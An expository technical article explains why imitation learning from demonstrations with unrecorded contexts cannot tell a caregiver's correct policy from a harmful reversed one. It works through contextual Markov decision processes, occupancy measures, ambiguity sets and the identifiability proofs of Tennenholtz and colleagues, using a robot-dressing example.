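# Catastrophic expert policies: when demonstrations cannot tell a safe policy from a harmful one

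## What an imitation learner sees and what it has to infer

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying recorded behaviour. The agent that supplied the recordings is the expert, and the program that learns from them is the imitator. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the imitator's aim as coming close to the expert's performance on a reward, a score for how well the task is done, that the imitator never observes. People use the method for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, most adults can show how to grasp a cup, but few could write a formula that scores a grasp. Applications include self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game playing.

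Imitation works only to the extent that the recordings determine which policy to copy, and sometimes they don't. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) studied experts who act on information missing from the recordings. They proved that in this case the same data can fit two policies, either of which could be the best or the worst possible, depending on a reward the imitator does not know. They called such policies "catastrophic expert policies".

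A robot that helps disabled patients dress might learn from records of a human caregiver, who could tell at a glance whether a patient had a tremor, weak muscles or a limited range of movement. The records contain the positions of arm and sleeve and the caregiver's movements, but not the patient's impairment. Tennenholtz and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated version of this task. They note that such gaps can arise from privacy rules, from systems whose recorded features keep changing, or from human experts perceiving more than the equipment records.

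### The decision process and its contexts

The standard model of a task that unfolds in steps is the Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, here the position of the arm and the sleeve, and the agent takes an action a_t, such as pulling the sleeve upwards. A transition function P(s′|s, a) gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward r(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the step was. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

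The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average:

v(π) = E[(1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, the setting in the dressing experiments, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the value also lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

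A patient's impairment fits awkwardly into this model because it affects everything that happens in a session but never changes during it. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) treats such a fixed feature separately, as a context x, because including it in the state would split the model into unconnected copies, with no action leading from one to another. Its medical example is diabetes, where the course of a patient's blood sugar over time depends heavily on age and gender. In a contextual Markov decision process, each context has its own transitions P(s′|s, a, x) and rewards r(s, a, x), but all contexts share the same states and actions.

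In Tennenholtz and colleagues' version, the environment draws one context x from a fixed distribution ρ at the start of each episode (a single dressing session, for example) and keeps it until the episode ends. An agent that sees x can use it to choose actions, so its policy is π(a|s, x).

Earlier work differs on whether the learner sees the context in advance. Hallak and colleagues focused on learners that must infer it during the episode. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, assumed that the learner has it from the start, as a doctor has laboratory results before treatment begins. The dressing robot's case is mixed because the caregiver saw the impairment and the robot will see it once it starts work, but the records omit it.

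### Occupancy

Much of the theory of imitation deals with how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there. The occupancy of a policy, given a context, is

d^π(s, a|x) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | x)

which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on the pair (s, a). Averaging over contexts gives

d^π_ρ(s, a) = Σ_x ρ(x) d^π(s, a|x)

A two-step task in which the second step repeats is enough to show the arithmetic. At the start, the caregiver either pulls the sleeve straight up or first braces the patient's arm. The session then stays in the resulting state, "pulled" or "braced", where the only action is to hold. In this example, the caregiver pulls for the 75% of patients who have limited movement and braces for the 25% who have a tremor. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 1 − γ = 0.1, and all later steps together have weight 0.9.

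| State and action | Limited movement | Tremor | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, pull | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| start, brace | 0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| pulled, hold | 0.9 | 0 | 0.675 |
| braced, hold | 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

Each column adds up to one. Someone with the caregiver's records can estimate the last column but cannot directly observe the two before it.

### Two ways to imitate

Behavioural cloning fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state, using the state and action recorded at each step, much as one trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The simplest version chooses the policy that disagrees with the expert on the fewest recorded steps. A common alternative is to minimise the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Foster and colleagues call cloning the dominant approach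 when the learner has only recordings.

An imitation learner's errors can compound. A small slip early in the session moves the sleeve to a position that the caregiver never let it reach, where the fitted policy has few examples behind it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low prediction error does not guarantee success once a robot is running. How much worse the problem gets with longer tasks is debated. The usual analysis bounds the loss by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long may need four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved that the growth is only linear when the policy is trained with logarithmic loss, provided the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step.

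In both analyses, the loss shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose. The dressing records don't meet this condition. The caregiver's choice depends on the patient's impairment, which isn't recorded, so no rule based only on the recorded state can reproduce it. With the logarithmic loss and the numbers in the table, cloning would learn to pull 75% of the time and brace 25% of the time, regardless of the patient. If the robot then met the same mix of patients, 62.5% of them would get the treatment that the caregiver would have chosen (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). More records of the same kind would not raise that figure.

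Distribution matching works on whole courses of behaviour instead of single predictions. It adjusts the policy until its occupancy equals the expert's. The standard example is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced. Two models train against each other:

1. The learner tries out its current policy in the environment and collects pairs of states and actions.
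2. A classifier g trains to tell those pairs from the expert's, by maximising the average of log g(s, a) over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − g(s, a)) over the learner's.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), with the classifier's output standing in for the missing reward, and so moves towards behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert.

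Once the two occupancies are equal, no classifier can do better than guess. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies minus a bonus for keeping the policy random. The divergence measures how much the occupancies differ and is zero only when they are equal. Other methods in the family use other measures. Ho and Ermon point out that an exact match would be a poor target in practice, because a finite set of recordings leaves out most state–action pairs in a large environment, and the learner would have to avoid all the missing pairs. Unlike cloning, GAIL needs trial runs in the environment, but it doesn't need the true reward or further help from the expert.

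In an ordinary Markov decision process, matching the expert's occupancy is enough for two reasons. First, each occupancy determines a unique policy in the states that the policy reaches, given by π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′). Second, a policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by occupancy, v(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r(s, a). A learner with the expert's occupancy therefore earns the expert's value under any reward function, so it does not need to know the reward.

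Missing contexts undermine both. With contexts the value becomes

v(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a|x) r(s, a, x)

and this depends on the separate columns of the table, one for each kind of patient. The records supply only their average, and many sets of columns can have the same average. Bracing an arm may be right for one patient and pointless for another, and the average has no entry for that difference.

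### Too little data, or the wrong kind

More records reduce some of a learner's uncertainty. In the example, the caregiver begins by bracing the arm in 25% of sessions. An estimate of this share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 40 sessions and about 0.7 percentage points with 4,000.

Other gaps remain at any sample size. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two kinds of gap with a thought experiment, which Manski (2022) quotes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. He supposed that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, as if from infinitely many of them, and asked what would still be uncertain. A quantity is identifiable if two different values of it can never produce the same distribution of data. For a parameter θ with data distribution P_θ, this means the mapping from θ to P_θ is one-to-one.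 *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) extends the definition to cover a single quantity within a larger model, even if other parts of the model are not identifiable.

The dressing records determine some quantities but not others. Suppose the caregiver braces only patients with a tremor, though perhaps not all of them, and nothing else in the records differs between patients. Let p be the share of patients with a tremor and q the share of those patients whose arm the caregiver braces. Bracing then occurs in a fraction pq of sessions. If that fraction is 0.25, even infinitely many sessions would establish only that pq = 0.25. The records would fit a ward where a quarter of the patients have a tremor and the caregiver braces all of them (p = 0.25, q = 1), but also a ward where half have a tremor and the caregiver braces half of them (p = q = 0.5). The product pq is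 identifiable, but p could be anything from 0.25 to 1. Since q is part of the caregiver's policy, the policy is not identifiable either.

More sessions of the same kind would not solve this problem. The only two remedies, as Manski notes, are stronger assumptions and a different kind of data. On the ward, one could assume that tremor is as common there as in some population with known figures, or one could note the impairment in each record. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue more broadly in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that not every decision problem would eventually be solved by more data, memory and computation.

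### What the learner has to work with

In the central problem of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the learner holds n recorded episodes, each a sequence of states and actions. The expert followed an optimal policy π_E and saw the context throughout. The chance that a given sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_H enters the records is

Σ_x ρ_e(x) ν(s_0|x) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, x) π_E(a_t|s_t, x)

where ν gives the probability of each starting state and ρ_e is the distribution of contexts among the expert's episodes. Every factor may depend on x, and the records reflect only the sum. The learner also has access to the environment in which it will act, its deployment, where contexts follow a distribution ρ_o.

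| | In the demonstrations | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | recorded | observed |
| Context of each episode | missing | observed from the start |
| How often each context occurs | ρ_e, unknown | ρ_o, known |
| Reward | missing | missing |

The task is to find a policy π(a|s, x) that uses the context x and has the highest possible value at deployment. The learner can try out policies in the deployment environment without limit, but it does not observe the reward.

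Nothing guarantees that ρ_e equals ρ_o. An unknown difference between them is a hidden shift, and the simulated dressing task shows how large one can be. By default, 10% of the patients the robot meets have no impairment, 40% have limited movement, 30% have weakness and 20% have a tremor. In one of the altered distributions that Tennenholtz and colleagues used for the expert's data, 70% have a tremor and each of the other groups makes up 10%. Their stronger shift drew 80% of the expert's patients from an altered distribution and the rest from the default one. With this altered distribution, patients with a tremor would make up 60% of the expert's records but 20% of the patients the robot meets. The analysis assumes that every context found at deployment also occurs somewhere in the demonstrations. Otherwise, a robot could meet patients with a tremor and have nothing to copy, because the caregiver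 never treated one.

For any policy it considers, the learner can compute the occupancy for each kind of patient and average the results using the frequencies ρ_o. It can compare this average only with a single average from the records, which is weighted by frequencies ρ_e that the learner does not know.

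## The set of policies that fit the same demonstrations

A learner can fail to identify the expert's policy even when it knows how often each context occurs in the demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues start with this case, in which there is no hidden shift, so ρ_e equals ρ_o. Since the learner knows ρ_o, it also knows ρ_e and can rule out every policy whose average occupancy differs from that of the demonstrations.

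The deterministic policies that remain, meaning those that always take the same action in the same state and context, form the ambiguity set of the expert's policy π_E:

Υ(π_E) = {deterministic π : d^π_{ρ_o}(s, a) = d^{π_E}_{ρ_e}(s, a) for every s and a}

The set can contain several policies because, with contexts, different policies can share the same average occupancy. Without contexts, it would contain only one, because each occupancy belongs to a single policy, as Ho and Ermon note.

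### Two equally common contexts

A three-state example from Tennenholtz and colleagues shows how bad the other policies in the set can be. The agent starts every episode in state A, chooses to move to B or C, and stays there until the episode ends. In context 1, each step in B earns a reward of 1 and each step in C earns nothing. In context 2, the rewards are swapped. The caregiver's choice between pulling the sleeve and bracing the arm has the same structure.

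The expert sees the context and goes to B in context 1 and to C in context 2. A "reversed" policy does the opposite, so it always chooses wrongly. Suppose each context occurs in half of the episodes and γ is again 0.9, which gives the first step a weight of 0.1 and the remaining steps a combined weight of 0.9.

| State and action | Expert, context 1 | Expert, context 2 | Expert, average | Reversed, context 1 | Reversed, context 2 | Reversed, average |
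|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go to B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| A, go to C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B, stay | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C, stay | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

The two averages are identical. (The original paper's formula does not divide the 0.1 at A between the two actions, but the conclusion is the same.) The expert earns 1 at every step except the first, so its value is 0.9. The reversed policy has a value of 0, the lowest possible.

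Looking at complete episodes wouldn't help either, because under each policy half of them go from A to B and half from A to C, and they stay there.

Even if the learner knows that the expert acted optimally, it still cannot tell which policy the expert followed. Under a reward given for C in context 1 and for B in context 2, the reversed policy would have value 0.9 and the expert's policy value zero. The learner sees no rewards, so it cannot tell which of the two rewards the expert was pursuing.

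The set grows quickly with the number of contexts. If there are four equally common contexts and B is right in two of them, six deterministic policies choose B in half of all episodes. One of the six is always right, one is always wrong and four are right half the time. With ten contexts, five of which favour B, there are 252 such policies.

### When one context is more common

Now suppose context 1 occurs in 70% of episodes and the learner knows this. The expert goes to B in 70% of episodes, but the reversed policy would go there in only 30%, so the learner can use the records to rule it out. The learner can also rule out always going to B and always going to C, which leaves the expert's policy as the only deterministic one.

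With unlimited data, any imbalance between the contexts would be enough to tell the expert's policy from the reversed one, but a small imbalance may not be enough when data is limited. If context 1 occurs in 51% of episodes, the expert goes to B in 51% of episodes and the reversed policy would do so in 49%. An estimate from 400 episodes has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to separate the two. Tennenholtz and colleagues allow for such near-matches with a looser version of the set, the "δ-ambiguity set", which contains every deterministic policy whose occupancy is within δ of the expert's for each state and action. In the 51% example, the reversed policy's occupancies differ from the expert's by at most 0.018, so the set includes the reversed policy for any larger δ.

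The restriction to deterministic policies matters more. Let p be the probability that a policy goes to B in context 1, and q the probability that it does so in context 2. A policy fits the records if

0.7p + 0.3q = 0.7

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes the general case, in which the data determine how often each state, action and next state occur together, averaged over contexts, but not the expert's policy within each context.

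The equation gives p = 1 − 3q/7, and q can take any value from 0 to 1. A policy is right when it goes to B in context 1 or to C in context 2, which happens in a fraction 0.7p + 0.3(1 − q) of episodes. For the policies that fit the demonstrations, this fraction is 1 − 0.6q.

| Policy | Goes to B in context 1 | Goes to B in context 2 | Goes to B overall | Right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | always | never | 70% | 100% | 0.9 |
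| Ignores the context | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% | 0.522 |
| Worst that fits | 4/7 (about 57%) | always | 70% | 40% | 0.36 |
| Reversed | never | always | 30% | 0% | 0 |

So if the learner allows randomized policies, it cannot rule out one that is right only 40% of the time. More generally, if the more common context has frequency ρ, the worst policy that fits the demonstrations is right in a fraction 2ρ − 1 of episodes. That fraction is zero when the contexts are equally common, 2% when ρ is 0.51 and 80% when ρ is 0.9, so the possible harm shrinks gradually as the contexts become less balanced. The official ambiguity set does not show this, because it excludes the harmful policy as soon as ρ differs from one half.

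Considering only deterministic policies can exclude the policy of an optimal expert. The restriction has some justification, because every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, and an optimal expert has a reason to randomise only between equally good actions. An expert who went to B with probability 4/7 in context 1 would therefore have to be indifferent between B and C there. This could happen if both states give a reward of 1 in context 1 and only B does in context 2. The random policy is then optimal, with a value of 0.9. A learner that considered only deterministic policies would go to B in context 1 and to C in context 2, and would get a value of 0.63.

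Human experts also make mistakes, which can look like deliberate randomness. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example with a single decision, where noise replaces the expert's action at an unknown rate. Suppose the expert always takes action a*, and noise replaces 30% of its actions. The data would look the same if noise replaced only 10%, and the expert took a* with probability 7/9 and otherwise drew its action from the same distribution as the noise. Assuming a deterministic expert excludes the second explanation, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

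The imitator's training may also favour random policies, as GAIL's does through its bonus for randomness. In the 70% example, the most random policy that fits ignores the context, because for a fixed overall share of B, the bonus is largest when p and q are equal. If GAIL matched the expert's occupancy exactly and used the bonus only to break ties, it would choose this policy and be right 58% of the time.

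### Why the learner cannot discard any member

Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues extends the argument beyond the three-state example. It again assumes that ρ_e equals ρ_o. Take any policy π_0 in the ambiguity set of an optimal expert. According to the theorem, π_0 has the same ambiguity set as the expert's policy, and if the two policies differ, there is a reward under which π_0 is optimal and the expert's policy is not. The proof has four steps:

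1. Since π_0 and the expert's policy have the same average occupancy, any policy that matches one also matches the other. If π_0 had produced the records, the learner would have arrived at the same set of candidates.
2. Define a reward r_0 that pays 1 for the action that π_0 takes in the current state and context, and 0 for any other action.
3. Under r_0, π_0 earns 1 at every step, so its value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1. No policy can do better when rewards lie between 0 and 1.
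4. Any other policy earns nothing when it departs from π_0. Its value is 1 minus the discounted share of time that it spends on such departures, which is less than 1 if it ever makes one. This makes π_0 the only optimal policy.

The learner would need evidence against r_0 to discard π_0, but the records contain no rewards. Assuming that the expert is optimal doesn't shrink the set, because every policy in it is optimal for some reward function.

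Step 4 needs a small qualification, because a policy that differs from π_0 only in situations it never reaches also earns 1 at every step. In the three-state example, the expert never enters C in context 1, so what it would do there affects neither the records nor its value. The theorem holds if we treat policies as the same whenever they act alike in every situation they reach. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) makes a similar allowance in its proof that each occupancy has its own policy, letting the agent take arbitrary actions in a state with zero occupancy.

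The proof also explains why the set contains only deterministic policies. No reward can make a random policy the only optimum. If a policy that mixes two actions is optimal, both actions must be equally good, so a policy that always takes one of them is optimal too.

The theorem shows that the expert's policy could be suboptimal under another reward. Unlike the three-state example, it doesn't show by how much. If r_0 rewards the reversed policy's actions, and both policies stay put after the first step, the expert's policy loses only the first step's reward and still has value 0.9. Its value falls to zero under the swapped reward, which is given for being in the opposite state.

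A learner could also reasonably give r_0 little weight, because it rewards following a particular policy, whereas people usually care about results, such as getting a sleeve onto an arm. This helps when π_0 is a complicated policy that no simple goal would explain, but not in the three-state example, where the swapped reward is as simple as the true one. Even when it helps, the learner would have to get its view of which rewards are plausible from somewhere other than the records.

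### Complete episodes and averages

The learner's recordings of complete episodes show which actions occurred together in one episode. The ambiguity set is defined by comparing occupancies, which leave out this information.

A task has two steps and two equally common contexts. At each step the agent plays L or R, and its first action has no effect on the second step. The expert plays LL in context 1 and RR in context 2, so L and R each make up half of the actions at each step. Four deterministic policies produce these frequencies. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the agent receives a reward for each action that matches the expert's.

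| Context 1 | Context 2 | L at each step | Episodes in the records | Actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | RR | 50% | LL and RR | all |
| LR | RL | 50% | LR and RL | half |
| RL | LR | 50% | LR and RL | half |
| RR | LL | 50% | LL and RR | none |

All four policies are in the ambiguity set, but a single LL episode rules out the two in the middle, leaving only the best and the worst. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe the set as the policies that a learner cannot distinguish from the expert's using the expert data. That is true only if the learner reduces the data to occupancies. If it uses complete episodes, the set can be too large.

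Complete episodes can also rule out random policies without assuming the expert is deterministic. A policy that chose at random between L and R at each step would sometimes produce LR or RL, and the expert's records contain neither. This reasoning assumes that a random expert would make a new choice at each step, because one who tossed a coin at the start of the episode and stuck with the result would also produce only LL and RR. In the three-state example, only one choice per episode matters, so there is no second choice to compare it with.

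Most imitation methods nevertheless work with occupancies. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives two reasons. Matching the expert's occupancy guarantees the expert's value, as long as the reward doesn't depend on a hidden context. The learner also only has to search among memoryless policies, because for any policy that uses the history of the episode, there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that frequencies of states and actions describe only short-term behaviour, so a learner can match them and still miss the long-term pattern. In the two-step task, a memoryless learner who cannot see the contexts matches the occupancy by tossing a coin at each step, which produces LL, LR, RL and RR equally often.

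Matching complete episodes can require far more demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli proved that for some experts with memory, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations are not enough, where S is the number of states and H the number of steps. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is just under a billion. Even with that many demonstrations and complete knowledge of the environment, the learner produces a distribution of episodes that differs from the expert's by at least 0.18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

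Guarantees for matching complete episodes therefore tend to need extra assumptions. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) assumes that the demonstrator has bounded memory, so its next actions depend only on a fixed number of recent steps. The paper's guarantee for matching behaviour at each point in time separately doesn't need this assumption. A hidden context can violate the assumption. Suppose a caregiver's first movement depends on the patient's impairment, the next hundred are the same for every patient, and the last depends on the impairment again. To predict the last movement from the recording, a learner would have to look back more than a hundred steps.

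Still, hidden contexts are a much simpler source of long-range patterns than arbitrary memory, because the records mix only a few kinds of episode, which a learner can try to sort. In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) group episodes by how the environment responded to the same action in the same state. Their method requires at least one state and action, common enough in the data, where the environments respond differently. The number of episodes it needs grows only in proportion to the number of states, but also depends on how much the contexts differ. In a simulated grid with two hidden environments, the method sorted 96.6% of episodes correctly, compared with 73.2% for a standard algorithm started from random guesses.

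When the environment responds the same way in every context, the expert's behaviour can still separate the groups. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) studies mixtures of agents who pursue different rewards and choose better actions more often than worse ones, though some groups do so more consistently than others. It proves that the distribution of sufficiently long episodes determines each group's reward, consistency and share of the data, if rewards that lead to the same behaviour are treated as one. Episodes of 11 steps are enough for two groups that differ only in their rewards in a three-state environment. The proof requires a known environment in which every state is reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover the three-state example in which B and C have no exit.

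The length of the episodes matters as well as their number. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with ten-step episodes, training on more episodes improved the reward estimates but did little to help sort individual episodes.

Their result holds only up to relabelling, meaning that the data determine the groups but not their names. That is harmless in their application, where a biologist wants to know how many kinds of migration a population of storks contains, but an imitator has to know which behaviour belongs to which context. In the two-step task, it can learn that half of the episodes are LL and half are RR and still attach the groups to the wrong contexts, which gives the reversed policy. If context 1 made up 70% of the episodes, the imitator could identify the larger group as context 1, but only if it already knew that context 1 was more common.

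## Catastrophic expert policies: the definition and the impossibility proof

A learner can use an imbalance between contexts to rule out the reversed policy, but only if it knows how often each context occurs in the demonstrations. In the dressing example, the records show pulling in 75% of sessions and bracing in the rest. They are consistent with a caregiver who pulls for patients with limited movement and braces for patients with a tremor, on a ward where 75% of patients have limited movement. They are equally consistent with a caregiver who does the opposite, on a ward where 75% have a tremor. If one caregiver treats every patient correctly, the other treats none of them correctly.

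Tennenholtz and colleagues generalised this example in a theorem, which rests on two definitions.

### Two definitions and a theorem

Definition 2 concerns what the records can distinguish. Policies π_1, …, π_k are non-identifiable if there are context distributions ρ_1, …, ρ_k such that, for every state s, action a and pair i ≠ j,

d^{π_i}_{ρ_i}(s, a) = d^{π_j}_{ρ_j}(s, a)

Each policy is paired with its own distribution of contexts, whereas the ambiguity set compares all policies under the known deployment frequencies. The two caregivers are non-identifiable because each pulls 75% of the time on a ward with a suitable mix of contexts.

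Definition 3 concerns what is at stake. It uses the set of catastrophic policies under a given reward, which are those with the lowest attainable value:

Π† = arg min_π v(π)

Policies π_1, …, π_k are catastrophic expert policies if there are rewards r_1, …, r_k such that each π_i is optimal under r_i and catastrophic under r_j for at least one j ≠ i. All policy values here are computed with the deployment frequencies ρ_o.

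Theorem 2 states that if there are at least as many contexts as actions, |X| ≥ |A|, and the transitions are context-free, so that P(s′|s, a, x) = P(s′|s, a, x′) for all contexts x and x′, then there exist two policies that are both non-identifiable and catastrophic expert policies. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations are then useless for imitation without further information about ρ_e or the reward.

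Read literally, Definition 3 is too easy to satisfy. Under a reward that always equals 0.5, every policy has value 0.5, which is both the highest and the lowest value attainable. Setting r_1 and r_2 to this constant makes any two policies catastrophic expert policies, even two that differ only in how they treat one rare kind of patient. Requiring the best and worst values to differ under each reward would fix this. The proof of the theorem exceeds that requirement in its main case, where each policy has value 1 under its own reward and 0 under the other's.

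Definition 2 has a smaller gap, because its context distributions may omit some contexts. If every patient in the records had a tremor, two policies that agree only on patients with a tremor would count as non-identifiable. Tennenholtz and colleagues close this gap by separately assuming that every context found at deployment also occurs in the demonstrations.

The word "catastrophic" is also weaker here than in ordinary use. If every way of dressing a patient scored between 0.9 and 1, a policy that always scored 0.9 would be catastrophic. A policy that injured nearly every patient would not count as catastrophic if another policy could injure more. The values 1 and 0 don't measure absolute harm. They only mark the ends of the reward scale, so a reward of 0 could stand for a sleeve left half on or for a broken arm.

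### The proof

Tennenholtz and colleagues begin with one state, two contexts x_0 and x_1, and two actions a_0 and a_1. Let d\*(a) be the share of action a in the records.

1. Let π_1 take a_0 in context x_0 and a_1 in context x_1. Let π_2 do the opposite.
2. Pair π_1 with a population where x_0 has frequency d\*(a_0) and x_1 has frequency d\*(a_1). Pair π_2 with the population that has these frequencies swapped. Both policies then take a_0 in a share d\*(a_0) of cases, so they are non-identifiable.
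3. Let r_1 pay 1 whenever the action is the one π_1 would take in the current context, and 0 otherwise. Define r_2 in the same way for π_2.
4. Under r_1, π_1 always earns 1. Under r_2 it always earns 0, because the two policies never agree. For π_2 the values are reversed. No value can be above 1 or below 0, so each policy is optimal under one reward and catastrophic under the other.

Step 4 makes no use of the context frequencies. The values are therefore 1 and 0 whatever mix of patients the robot meets.

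The general construction matches each action a_i with a context x_i. Policy π_1 takes a_i in context x_i, while π_2 takes the next action on the list, returning to a_0 after the last. With three actions, and records that show 50% pulling, 30% bracing and 20% waiting, it looks like this:

| Context | Action under π_1 | Frequency paired with π_1 | Action under π_2 | Frequency paired with π_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
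| x_0 | pull | 50% | brace | 30% |
| x_1 | brace | 30% | wait | 20% |
| x_2 | wait | 20% | pull | 50% |

Both policies reproduce the recorded shares but disagree in every context. The same kind of reward as before gives one policy a value of 1 and the other a value of 0.

The indexing in the published proof returns to the start of the list of actions one place too early. With two actions, π_2 would then take a_0 in both contexts. This is easy to correct, but two other limitations need more work. The proof covers only a single state, although the theorem is about tasks with many. It also has a problem when there are more contexts than actions, because it gives the leftover contexts no weight in the demonstrations and no reward. If 40% of the patients the robot meets belong to leftover contexts, the better policy has value 0.6 instead of 1, and the demonstrations lack some of the contexts found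 at deployment. If all the patients do, every policy has value 0. According to the proof, the result then "holds trivially", but this relies on the constant-reward loophole again.

A different construction avoids these problems. It divides the contexts into two groups and uses two routines, F and G, that take different actions in every state. Policy π_1 follows F in the first group and G in the second, and π_2 does the reverse. If F accounts for a share p of the recorded episodes, with 0 < p < 1, then π_1 fits the records when the first group has total frequency p, and π_2 fits them when that group has total frequency 1 − p. Rewarding the actions of one policy again gives that policy a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. The argument works for any number of states, as long as neither the transitions nor the starting states depend on the context, and every context can occur in the demonstrations.

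This construction needs only two contexts and two actions, so such a pair can exist even when |X| ≥ |A| fails. The condition ensures that deterministic policies can reproduce any shares d\* in the one-state task. With only two contexts, for example, no deterministic policy could have produced records containing five actions. Two of each is the minimum, because with one action there is only one policy, and with one context there are no unknown frequencies, so the occupancy determines the policy in every state it visits.

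### Swapping the context labels

Theorem 2 proves that at least one harmful pair of policies exists. Because of a symmetry in the data, any expert's policy also has counterparts that fit the same records.

Let σ be a permutation of the contexts, for example one that swaps tremor and limited movement. Apply it to both the policy and the frequencies:

π^σ(a|s, x) = π(a|s, σ(x)) and ρ^σ(x) = ρ(σ(x))

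The new policy treats each patient as the old one treated patients in context σ(x). If transitions and starting states are context-free, the probability of a complete episode under the new pair is

Σ_x ρ(σ(x)) ν(s_0) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) π(a_t|s_t, σ(x))

As x runs through all the contexts, so does σ(x). Writing y for σ(x) turns the sum into

Σ_y ρ(y) ν(s_0) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) π(a_t|s_t, y)

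which is the probability of the same episode under the original policy and frequencies. The two explanations therefore agree on every episode and not merely on average occupancies. More episodes, longer episodes or a better classifier cannot separate them, because there is no difference in the data to find.

Mixture models, which describe data drawn from several groups when nobody recorded each observation's group, have the same symmetry. Green (2017), in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, argues that this symmetry usually should not count as a failure of identification, because the labels serve only to pair each group's characteristics with its share of the population.

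Green makes an exception for labels that stand for groups identified in advance, as an imitator's contexts do. Green also points out that when labels have a meaning, the groups in a fitted model do not automatically have that meaning.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study an imitator that never observes the expert's extra information and acts on the history of the episode. They accept that the expert's policy is generally impossible to identify without further assumptions. They assume that noise in the recorded actions is added to the expert's intended action and is independent of the noise a fixed number of steps earlier. These assumptions let them identify the best prediction of the intended action given the history, but not the hidden variables themselves. Swapping the context labels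 does not harm the imitator's policy, because it never uses them. But where the history does not distinguish the contexts, the policy can only average over them.

### How much a wrong labelling costs

The rewards in the proof make a wrong labelling as costly as possible. Under the reward that the expert was really pursuing, the cost may be smaller. Write v_x(y) for the value, in context x, of the behaviour that the expert reserves for context y. At deployment, the relabelled policy loses

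Σ_x ρ_o(x) [v_x(x) − v_x(σ(x))]

compared with the expert's. If the expert is optimal in every context, no term is negative. A term is zero when the two kinds of patient do equally well with either behaviour, and large when the right treatment for one is the wrong treatment for the other.

Suppose patients with limited movement get a value of 1 from pulling and 0.8 from bracing, while patients with a tremor get 1 from bracing and 0.3 from pulling. If the robot meets equal numbers of each, swapping the labels reduces the average value from 1 to 0.55. If pulling and bracing are the only options, 0.55 is the lowest attainable value, so the swapped policy is catastrophic by definition. If the robot could also leave patients undressed, for a value of 0, the same policy would be worse than the expert's but not catastrophic.

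With more contexts, many wrong labellings are partly right. Take the four groups in the dressing simulation (no impairment, limited movement, weakness and tremor), and suppose each needs its own routine, with a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for any other. There are 24 ways to assign four routines to four groups:

| Groups that get the right routine | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
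| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 |

An imitator that picked an assignment at random would treat 25% of patients correctly on average, however common each group is. It would have a 9 in 24 chance of treating none of them correctly.

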